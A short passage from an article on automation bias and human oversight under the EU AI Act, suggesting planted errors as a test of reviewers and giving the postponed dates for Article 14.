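The duty to make people aware of over-reliance is probably too weak by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on AI providers neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance. The experiments on reviewers support this concern. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would give a company direct evidence of whether its oversight works.

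Companies still have time to collect that evidence. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.
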